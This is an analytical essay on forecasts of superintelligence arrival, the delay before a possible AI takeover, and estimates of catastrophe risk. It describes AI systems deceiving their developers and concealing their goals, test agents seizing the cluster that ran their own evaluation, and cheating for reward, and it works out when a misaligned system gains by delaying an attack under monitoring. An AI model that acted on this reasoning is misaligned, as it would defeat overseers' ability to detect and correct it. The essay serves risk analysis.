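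The shift in April 2026 came mostly from evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited a new version of METR's measurements and results from three new models. Both forecasters had believed time horizons doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now put this at four months and Lifland at four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. This requirement is a matter of judgement, unlike the doubling time, which METR can measure. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

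By August the team had found a weakness in the method, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team preferred, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in May 2028. All three methods gave him similar dates, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident, though he had chosen the inputs to all three himself.

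Then METR estimated, in a report on Anthropic, that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. The speedup was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

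Several checks on the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher gave results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how far it had automated its research tasks pointed to late 2027, and employees' own estimates of how much AI sped up their work pointed to mid-2028. Using the speed-up that comes with each point on an index of AI capabilities gave July or December 2027. The earliest date came from keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the factor of 1.7.

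These methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because most use recent data from inside a single company. The February date also comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. The authors couldn't establish why the model had been wrong, so there is little reason to trust those runs' predictions of what happens next. Much also depends on METR's estimate. The 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same calculation gives only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

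The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the team was right to move its dates earlier but had gone somewhat too far. He gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown. He also thought people who needed METR to tell them about the acceleration should have changed their minds months earlier.

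### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

Even forecasters with early medians can give some probability to dates more than a century away. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 10th to 90th percentile ranges for superintelligence in the team's January 2026 forecasts were 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. Lifland's range is consistent with his December forecast, in which his 90th percentile for automated coding alone was 2085.

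Kokotajlo's numbers are harder to reconcile. In December he gave only a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050, but his 90th percentile for superintelligence was 2195, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. Both fit only if he gave at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence still doesn't exist in 2195. This is possible in the model, because an intelligence explosion can fizzle out, but the 2195 figure may also have been raw output that he hadn't adjusted.

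Later forecasts are also wide. Ord's March 2026 forecast for transformative AI has an 80% range of 2029 to 2126. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the probability of automated coding at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered them because they felt too confident. In the November forecast, team members put the probability of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so even the most confident member left 35% for later dates.

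Survey results can look much narrower than one person's forecast. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. This five-year spread measures how much people disagreed about their medians, not how unsure each of them was. All 59 could have answered 2033 while each left a 25% chance that AGI would come after 2060. The middle half of Alexander's forecast does measure one person's uncertainty, and it spans eighteen years, from 2027 to 2045.

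Forty-eight of the 59 respondents also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and the median answer was 2030. A typical respondent therefore put about a quarter of the probability before 2030, another quarter in the next three years, and half after 2033, but nobody asked how that half was spread over later years. To get a group's probability for each decade, we would have to average the respondents' whole distributions. If one person gives AGI by 2035 a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, even though neither person's own estimate is near 50%.

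The respondents were also an unusual group, because people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave much later medians of 2047 or 2116. The commenter who reported Kokotajlo's range read the survey as showing that the middle half of respondents' median dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Much of AI's recent progress has come since the survey, so the academics might well give earlier dates now.

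More recent doubts are about whether AI will transform the world soon. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) expected models to keep improving rapidly but didn't think a fast takeoff was close, and expected the full economic effect to take a while. In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert quoted by Antena 3, said that many people had moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, and he stressed the enormous inertia of the real world. By April, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates earlier again. Murray's point about inertia is stronger, but inertia in hospitals and government offices delays the effects of AI much more than it delays a company's building the first superintelligence.

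Another argument for late arrival is that exponential growth always levels off eventually. This is true, but it doesn't show when growth will level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that they would soon flatten. The next model came out above the forecast. The possibility of a plateau is still a good reason to keep some probability on late dates, but a poor reason to move the median to whenever a plateau would be convenient.

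### Swapping one milestone for another

In one survey, the academics' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task without help, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An AI that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap is probably an effect of the wording.

Smaller changes in the milestone also matter when the forecast dates fall in different decades. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for automated coding and December 2030 for expert-level AI. He therefore thought automated coding was more likely than not to arrive before 2030, but expert-level AI was not. His median for superintelligence must have been later still, because its threshold in the model is higher.

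The 59 leaders answered a question about AGI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical work. One said that an answer about computer jobs alone would have been one to three years earlier. Superintelligence requires greater cognitive ability than this kind of AGI but doesn't require robots, so it could arrive before or after it. The 2033 median could therefore be too early or too late as a date for superintelligence.

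The largest shift comes from dating superintelligence by when AI changes the economy. Alexander estimated a 50% chance that it would take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. If we simply add ten years to his distribution, the probability of reaching the second milestone by the end of 2039 is 32%, compared with 61% for the first. Using the economic date would therefore move almost half of the probability before 2040 to later decades, even though a system that could cause a catastrophe might already exist.

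### Late arrival and deliberate delay

Forecasters have two main reasons to expect existential catastrophe from superintelligence late in the century, which are residual risk and the right tail (the chance that superintelligence arrives late). Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never. If we treat his dates as dates for superintelligence and use Ord's 2020 estimate of 20% conditional risk, late arrival can add at most 5 percentage points to the total. The same calculation with Kokotajlo's December figure, a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, gives a limit of 1.2 points.

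Each decade in the tail also has a low probability. Suppose that 5 of Alexander's last 25 percentage points are the chance that superintelligence never arrives, and the other 20 are spread evenly from 2046 to the end of 2099. The chance of arrival is then 0.37 points a year, about a tenth of the yearly rate between 2028 and 2034. But if superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2046, the chance of its arriving by the end of the century would be 20/25, or 80%.

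Some of the tail may come from people choosing to wait. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list, not a prediction, that describes the best course year by year through 2040. The team's forecasts leave out such policies. Since August 2026 the team has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, which it finds more informative than guessing how likely a slowdown is.

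Anyone who wants the probability of what will actually happen has to put the slowdown back in. If q is the probability of a serious slowdown, then

P(arrival by t) = (1 − q) × P(by t at full speed) + q × P(by t with a slowdown)

The table applies this formula to invented figures. With a slowdown, most of the probability falls in the 2040s, on the assumption that an agreement usually holds until 2040 but sometimes breaks down.

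| Arrival | Full speed | Slowdown | Mixture, q = 30% | Mixture, q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 80% | 10% | 59.0% | 38.0% |
| 2030s | 15% | 20% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 2040s | 2% | 60% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 3% | 10% | 5.1% | 7.2% |

Both mixtures have two peaks, one in the 2020s and one in the 2040s. With a 60% chance of a slowdown, the median falls in the 2030s, even though arrival is less likely then than in the 2020s or the 2040s. A forecaster who reported only the median would direct attention to the wrong years.

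This adjustment suits the AI Futures Project's forecasts because they exclude a slowdown. The 59 leaders surveyed said when they expected AGI, so their answers should already allow for any delay they thought likely, and applying the formula to those answers would count the delay twice.

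## The delay before a system could take over

The delay between the arrival of superintelligence and the point of no return can move risk into a later decade. If a system arrives in 2038 and needs five years to take over, it adds to the risk of the 2040s, and a forecaster who leaves out the delay would wrongly count that risk in the 2030s.

A system's takeover could be delayed for three reasons. The system may first have to become more capable. It may also need to gain access to the physical world, through machines it controls or people who cooperate with it. If it is misaligned, it may wait until it judges that an attempt would succeed.

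Growth in capability could take days or months if better software is enough, and years or decades if it requires new chip factories and power stations. Gaining access could take days if hacking and hired helpers are enough, years if the system needs its own robots, and decades if people are slow to hand over important machinery. Holding back has no natural time limit and could last decades, because software doesn't age.

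These waits can overlap, so adding them up usually exaggerates the delay. If a system needs one year to improve its software and four years to build robots, and starts both at once, the delay is four years. It would be five only if work on the robots had to wait for the better software.

### Bostrom's argument for a fast takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might be able to take control of the world soon after it arrived. He called the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. His argument goes roughly like this:

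1. Once AI reaches about human level, AI does most of the work of improving AI.
2. Further improvements don't become harder quickly enough to cancel out this extra work.
3. Takeoff is therefore likely to be fast or moderate.
4. If takeoff is shorter than the leading project's head start, the leader finishes before any rival begins.
5. A superintelligence without rivals can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning advantages great enough for complete world domination.
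6. It would use that advantage.

Bostrom expressed the second premise as a ratio. The rate of improvement equals the effort going into it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving the system further, which he called recalcitrance. Suppose effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. If difficulty stays constant, then dI/dt = cI, where c is a constant, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If difficulty falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = cI², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If difficulty rises quickly enough, progress slows despite the extra effort. The number β in the AI Futures Model corresponds to recalcitrance.

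The fourth premise depends on how close the competitors are. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. A takeoff of a few weeks would fit easily into that gap, but one of two years would not. Rivals could also close the gap by stealing the leader's finished system. But a catastrophe doesn't require a single winner, because several AI systems could take over together.

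The fifth premise, that intelligence would give the system power, is the most disputed. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes several ways it could be false. Engineers might confine the system so that it can only answer questions, people might enhance their own abilities to keep up, or other AI systems might police it.

They also treat the sixth premise separately, because people might deter even a system with a decisive advantage by convincing it that an attack would not be in its interest. Bostrom discussed the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, which the United States did not use to rule the world. He thought an AI would have fewer of the scruples and internal disagreements that restrain human governments.

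### How long takeoff might last

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey of AI researchers suggests that most expected takeoff to last years or decades. They approached 549 people, and 170 replied. Respondents estimated how soon superintelligence would follow once AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

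In December 2025, Lifland forecast a much faster takeoff. He gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% in under three years, according to the AI Futures Project. The model's figures were 26% and 43%, which he raised partly to allow for automated chip research and production. An Automated Coder only has to replace programmers, so his forecast covers a larger gain in capability than the survey question did.

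The main disagreement is about whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the last. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a test for this. If doubling the effort that goes into algorithms at least doubles their quality, with the number of chips held constant, the feedback loop can sustain itself until it reaches some other limit. Estimates from past research are consistent with the loop being self-sustaining or not, though the article says there is a good chance that it is.

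The total time depends heavily on whether each doubling is faster or slower than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the model behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take 3.2 years. If each takes 20% longer, they take 26 years. The 20% figure is based only on Lifland's median settings for research taste. His actual forecast would be faster because computing power also grows.

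Later changes to the model narrowed the range of takeoff times at both ends. In August 2026 the team began to account for the time needed to train a new system before software improvements can take effect, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead thought automating hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore capped the time from an Automated Coder to expert-level AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model omits.

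Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought. By November 2026, the model predicted superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain the explosion. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had by then found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

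Most of these durations end when superintelligence arrives, so a forecast of that date already includes them. A forecaster who dates arrival by superintelligence and then adds two years for takeoff counts those years twice, but one who dates arrival by AGI or automated coding needs to add them.

The length of takeoff may also depend on when it happens. In the December 2025 model, 17% of all simulations had doublings that sped up at least as sharply as in the earlier *AI 2027* model, compared with 35% of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival makes takeoff faster. He thought a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. If either view is right, a forecaster shouldn't use the same delay for every decade.

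### Robots, factories and human hands

A superintelligence that needs its own industry would have to wait for factories to be built. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical growth to start after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. At first, AI would direct human workers. They estimate that this would roughly double each worker's output, triple output again through better management, and double the manual workforce, raising total output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then replace human labour and double in number about once a year with present technology. Molecular-scale manufacturing might eventually speed growth further.

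Damon Binder, a physicist, reached a similar figure by a different method in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* (July 2026). He used tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. He found that it could double roughly once a year, even with heavy regulation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder had shown such growth is possible but said very little about how likely it is.

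Robot production is growing more slowly today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years on average, and that output can't rise much above the current trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers (gearboxes for robot joints) limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Reaching that limit would take almost five doublings, or about 15 years at the current average rate and five years at one doubling a year. If AI-directed human workers first raised output tenfold, that would cover more than three of the five doublings.

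Fast industrial growth could also produce a decisive strategic advantage without a large lead in AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that started with a fifth of world output and doubled it every year would match the rest of the world combined after two years if output elsewhere stayed constant. If a misaligned AI ran that country's industry, it would already have much of the access it would otherwise have to wait for.

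*AI 2027* shows how these waits might fit together. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenario puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy around 2029. A misaligned system could attack as early as 2030, once it no longer needs people to keep it running. In the "race" ending, it deceives everyone until there are enough robots, then kills humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers catch the misalignment and build an aligned system, so there is no catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten suggests treating the timetable as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

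In the race ending, the attack comes about two and a half years after superintelligence, which is enough to move the attack from the 2020s to the 2030s. The point of no return comes earlier, since by the time of the attack the system has already captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people wouldn't resist. If that capture happened by the end of 2029, the catastrophe counts as occurring in the 2020s.

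A system that intends to kill everyone must first be able to maintain its own power stations and data centres, but one that only wants control can keep people working by paying, persuading or threatening them. Robot doubling times are therefore a better guide to the date of extinction than to the point of no return.

Several researchers expect the decisive moves to come before any robot army. Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI piloting robots to shoot people would already have done many things it wasn't supposed to do. He therefore stressed cyberattacks, which could come before any visible physical action. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In his November 2026 lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he lists four advantages AI would have in a conflict with humanity: hacking, politics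 and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Only the drones and robots clearly require large numbers of machines.

Christiano's probabilities also imply a short delay. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slows down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and significantly more than a 10% chance of takeover in that time. In his lectures he put the chance of takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly as they can. With no delay, superintelligence would therefore contribute at most a 17% chance of takeover within the year (one third times one half). If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in the year, a five-month delay would reduce this to about 10%. So he must either expect most delays to be shorter than that or think that weaker systems could take over.

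This is still an unusual view. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who work on such risks think takeover is more likely to be years away than months. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AI that has been through the feedback loop to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity very easily. Her prediction is about the time after the feedback loop, so it could be right even if the loop takes much longer to begin.

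### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use those products. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign factories and retrain workers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and they expect people to keep control of what AI systems are allowed to do.

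CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes one in which companies need years to fit AI into complicated work because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. In that scenario, investors lose patience and stop funding ever larger projects.

Slow customers, like the inertia that Murray stressed, do little to delay an AI company's own research, and a superintelligence could do much of the customising and reviewing itself. Competition might push governments to automate factories and armies before they feel ready, as happens in *AI 2027*. And a misaligned system that can break into computers doesn't need anyone to adopt it.

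The strength of these replies depends on what a takeover requires. If it requires millions of robots, then planning permission, public opposition and slow supply chains could delay it by years or decades. If it requires only stolen computing power and some human helpers, slow adoption adds little delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power still applies in that case, since defenders will have AI too. How much this helps depends on whether the defenders' systems are trustworthy and nearly as capable as the attacker.

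Other sceptics deny that a fast takeoff is coming at all. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years of research had produced no case of sustained self-improvement, and that progress still followed smooth trends funded by companies' growing investment. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, a year later, weakens the claim that nothing has accelerated, but it doesn't show that the process can continue without people.

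In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. The gap between forecasts and OpenAI's real-world figures widened between June and October 2026. This is mainly evidence that superintelligence will arrive later, because a system that fails at messy real-world work isn't yet better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. But if a forecast dates arrival by benchmark scores, the extra time belongs in the delay before a system could take over.

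People might also notice an attempted takeover and stop it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz lists several ways an attempt could stall. An AI that cheats to get a high score might stop once it has the score or because going further seems too risky, or its developers might discover the problem while they can still fix it. A failed attempt could lead governments to impose tighter controls, which would lengthen the delay for the next system. But Christiano worries that AI companies' security is too weak. If someone steals a dangerous system, its developer can no longer end the danger by switching it off.

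### Holding back until it can win

A misaligned system that would lose an open conflict has a reason to behave well for now and use the time to gain trust, money and access. But waiting is also risky, because its developers may discover the system's goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. The table shows this trade-off with invented figures for a system that aims to maximise its chance of taking over.

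| Years waited | Chance an attack succeeds | Overall chance if 10% a year are caught | Overall chance if 2% a year are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% | 87% |

For example, a system with a 10% yearly risk of discovery has an 81% chance of still being undetected after two years. If an attack at that point has a 90% chance of succeeding, the overall chance of success is 73%, and this is the system's best time to attack. With a 2% yearly risk, it does better to wait at least three years. Good monitoring therefore forces the system to attack sooner, when it is more likely to fail.

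Delayed betrayal can move much of the risk into the next decade. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 20% probability to catastrophe from systems that arrive during the 2030s, with arrival equally likely at any time in the decade. If every system waits five years before attacking, half of that probability, or 10 percentage points, falls in the 2040s.

If the forecaster dates catastrophes by the point of no return, less of the probability moves into the 2040s. Suppose people could stop each system for its first two years but not afterwards. Then only a fifth of the probability, or 4 points, moves. The other three years of waiting delay the attack but not the point of no return.

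### When the delay is negative

The delay could be negative, because a takeover may not require superintelligence. Thousands of copies of an AI that is only as good as a human expert could work together without rest, and an AI that is mediocre at most things could be superhuman at hacking or designing viruses.

In a small incident with some of the same features, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The incident shows that systems short of superintelligence can seize computers they were supposed to leave alone, though keeping them against a determined government would be much harder.

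Shulman suggests in the 2023 interview that an AI with weapons capable of mass casualties could bargain with governments much as a superpower does. It wouldn't need to be better than humans at everything, or to win a war.

Lifland's fears are also consistent with a negative delay, in which the point of no return comes before superintelligence. In November 2026 he wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months, as quoted by Mowshowitz. He and his colleagues think that using a misaligned Superhuman AI Researcher to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. That would be the point of no return if people could no longer correct the process from then on.

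A negative delay moves risk into earlier decades. If arrival is equally likely throughout the 2030s and the point of no return always comes two years before it, a fifth of the catastrophes belong to the 2020s. A weaker AI might also wipe out humanity without ever building a superintelligence, and a forecaster who counts only catastrophes that follow superintelligence would miss that case.

The simplest solution is to redefine arrival as the first time an AI could take over if it were misaligned, which is close to Ord's definition of transformative AI. The delay then can't be negative unless people lose the ability to prevent such a system before anyone builds it. The forecaster also has to use an earlier arrival date and estimate the conditional risk for this weaker system.

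### Short, medium and long delays

If arrival is equally likely at any time in a decade and the delay is always D years, the share of catastrophes that occur in the decade of arrival is 1 − D/10, for any D up to ten. That share is 95% for a six-month delay, 70% for a three-year delay and zero for a ten-year delay.

A forecaster who is unsure about the delay can take a weighted average. The distributions below are invented, but each fits a view described above. The short one suits someone who thinks hacking and human helpers are enough for a takeover. The medium one gives more weight to robots, and its typical delay is close to that of *AI 2027*. The long one suits someone who expects slow adoption and effective resistance.

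| Delay | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 85% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 to 5 years | 13% | 45% | 20% |
| 5 to 15 years | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| 15 to 45 years | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| **Catastrophes in the decade of arrival** | 90% | 63% | 28% |
| **In the next decade** | 10% | 30% | 34% |
| **Later** | 0% | 7% | 38% |

The calculation treats all delays within a range as equally likely. Delays of under a year average six months, so 95% of those catastrophes fall in the decade of arrival. The share is 70% for delays of one to five years, 12.5% for five to fifteen, and zero for longer ones. For the short distribution, the overall share is 0.85 × 95% + 0.13 × 70% + 0.02 × 12.5%, or 90%.

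These shares are too high for a system that arrives in the late 2020s, because little of the decade would be left. If arrival is equally likely at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, the share of catastrophes that fall in the 2020s is 73% with the short distribution, 33% with the medium one and 12% with the long one. So someone confident that superintelligence will arrive before 2030 could still put most of the resulting risk in the 2030s.

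## The chance that arrival ends in catastrophe

How likely a catastrophe is depends on the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe given arrival. The arrival distribution and the delay show only when a catastrophe would happen.

In 2020, Ord estimated a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if superintelligent AI arrives, and a 10% chance this century after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive. A forecaster who already has a probability of arrival for each decade should multiply those probabilities by 20%. Multiplying by 10% would count the chance of no arrival twice and, on Ord's figures, halve the total for the century to 5%.

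Ord's main reason for the 20% was that the people working on alignment found it extremely difficult. He told Wiblin and colleagues that these people weren't very hopeful, so he found it hard to see how anyone could put the chance of getting through safely above 80%. But he wasn't firm about the number. He thought someone who put the century's AI risk at 2%, rather than his 10%, didn't disagree with him much, because a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five in such an uncertain area. If that person agreed with him about arrival, their conditional risk would be 4%.

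A conditional risk also depends on its other assumptions. Some estimates, unlike Ord's 20%, assume that nobody takes precautions or that developers go as fast as they can, so they should be higher.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His estimate concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. This is a lower bar than superintelligence.

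Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
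| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Dividing the 5.1% by the 65% chance that such systems become feasible gives a conditional risk of 7.9%. But the 2070 deadline makes this figure too low, because if systems that could disempower humanity first became feasible in 2068, only a catastrophe in the next two years would count. Carlsmith noted that his numbers would be higher with a later deadline, or if he assumed that someone does develop sufficiently advanced systems.

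In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Earlier arrival can't explain the whole change, because even if he had become certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070, the product of the six probabilities would have risen only to 7.9%. So he must have raised at least one of the other probabilities, or added more for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, for which he would have added a percentage point or two in 2021. If he still put feasibility at 65%, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe if such systems become feasible was now above 15%.

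Carlsmith listed several ways this method can go wrong. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer chain of premises tends to produce a lower total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he considered this a weak check because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. With low and high guesses for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

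*AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, sorts the ways humanity might survive and uses them to estimate the probability of doom. Doom requires all of them to fail, so their probabilities of failure are multiplied, just as the probabilities of steps towards doom would be. But the wording can change the answer a lot. Someone who gives each of five steps towards doom a 70% probability gets a 17% chance of doom. The same person, asked about five ways of escaping, might give each only a 10% chance of working, which implies a 59% chance of doom.

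Some of Carlsmith's probabilities also depend on when AI arrives. In estimating how hard it would be to build safe systems, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress. He also expected people to get warning from a good number of smaller accidents before any trillion-dollar failure. If AI arrives before 2030, researchers will have had less than a decade since his report, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to learn from accidents. His 7.9% may therefore be unreliable for anyone who now expects AI much earlier than they did in 2021.

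Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (late 2025), he put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in the double digits, which is consistent with his 2022 revision.

### Christiano's ten years after powerful AI

In 2023 Paul Christiano directly guessed the probabilities of a list of outcomes, instead of deriving them from a chain of premises. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

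AI takeover accounts for 22 of Christiano's 46 percentage points: 15 for takeover by systems that humans built, and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that AI built later. He added 9 points for extinction from other causes, such as more destructive wars in a period of rapid change. The remaining 15 points cover other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others.

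Takeover is therefore slightly less than half of his total. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, has a similar split but much lower probabilities. Given AGI by 2070, it estimates a 6% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and 12% from all AGI-related causes. A forecaster who uses a figure for all catastrophes to estimate the chance of takeover alone could overestimate it by a factor of two.

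In 2023, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it. When a commenter asked about the chance without any such efforts, he raised it to about 50%.

When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he put the risk that month at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgements. The three years end in September 2029, so the full 15% falls within the 2020s. The implied annual risk rises from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two.

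These probabilities are unconditional, so the 15% isn't directly comparable with the conditional 22% from 2023. A 15% chance of takeover within three years would imply a 68% chance that powerful AI arrives in time to take over if his conditional risk were still 22%, or a 30% chance if that risk were 50%.

In November, Christiano gave a roughly 50% chance of takeover if AI is developed at full speed. That is close to his 2023 answer for a world that makes no effort to prevent takeover, though the two conditions aren't quite the same. Although his timeline has changed a lot, his view of how dangerous careless development would be has apparently changed little. Infobae reports that between September and November he raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds. He expects people to be more careful than the full-speed case assumes, but still thinks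 the risk is exceptionally high. He also stressed that no quantitative model or record of similar events supports any particular number.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk adds up over the time spent in a condition, such as living beside a volcano. A step risk comes from going through a transition, such as a parachute jump. Waiting a year makes the jump safer only if the jumper uses the year to train or to check the parachute.

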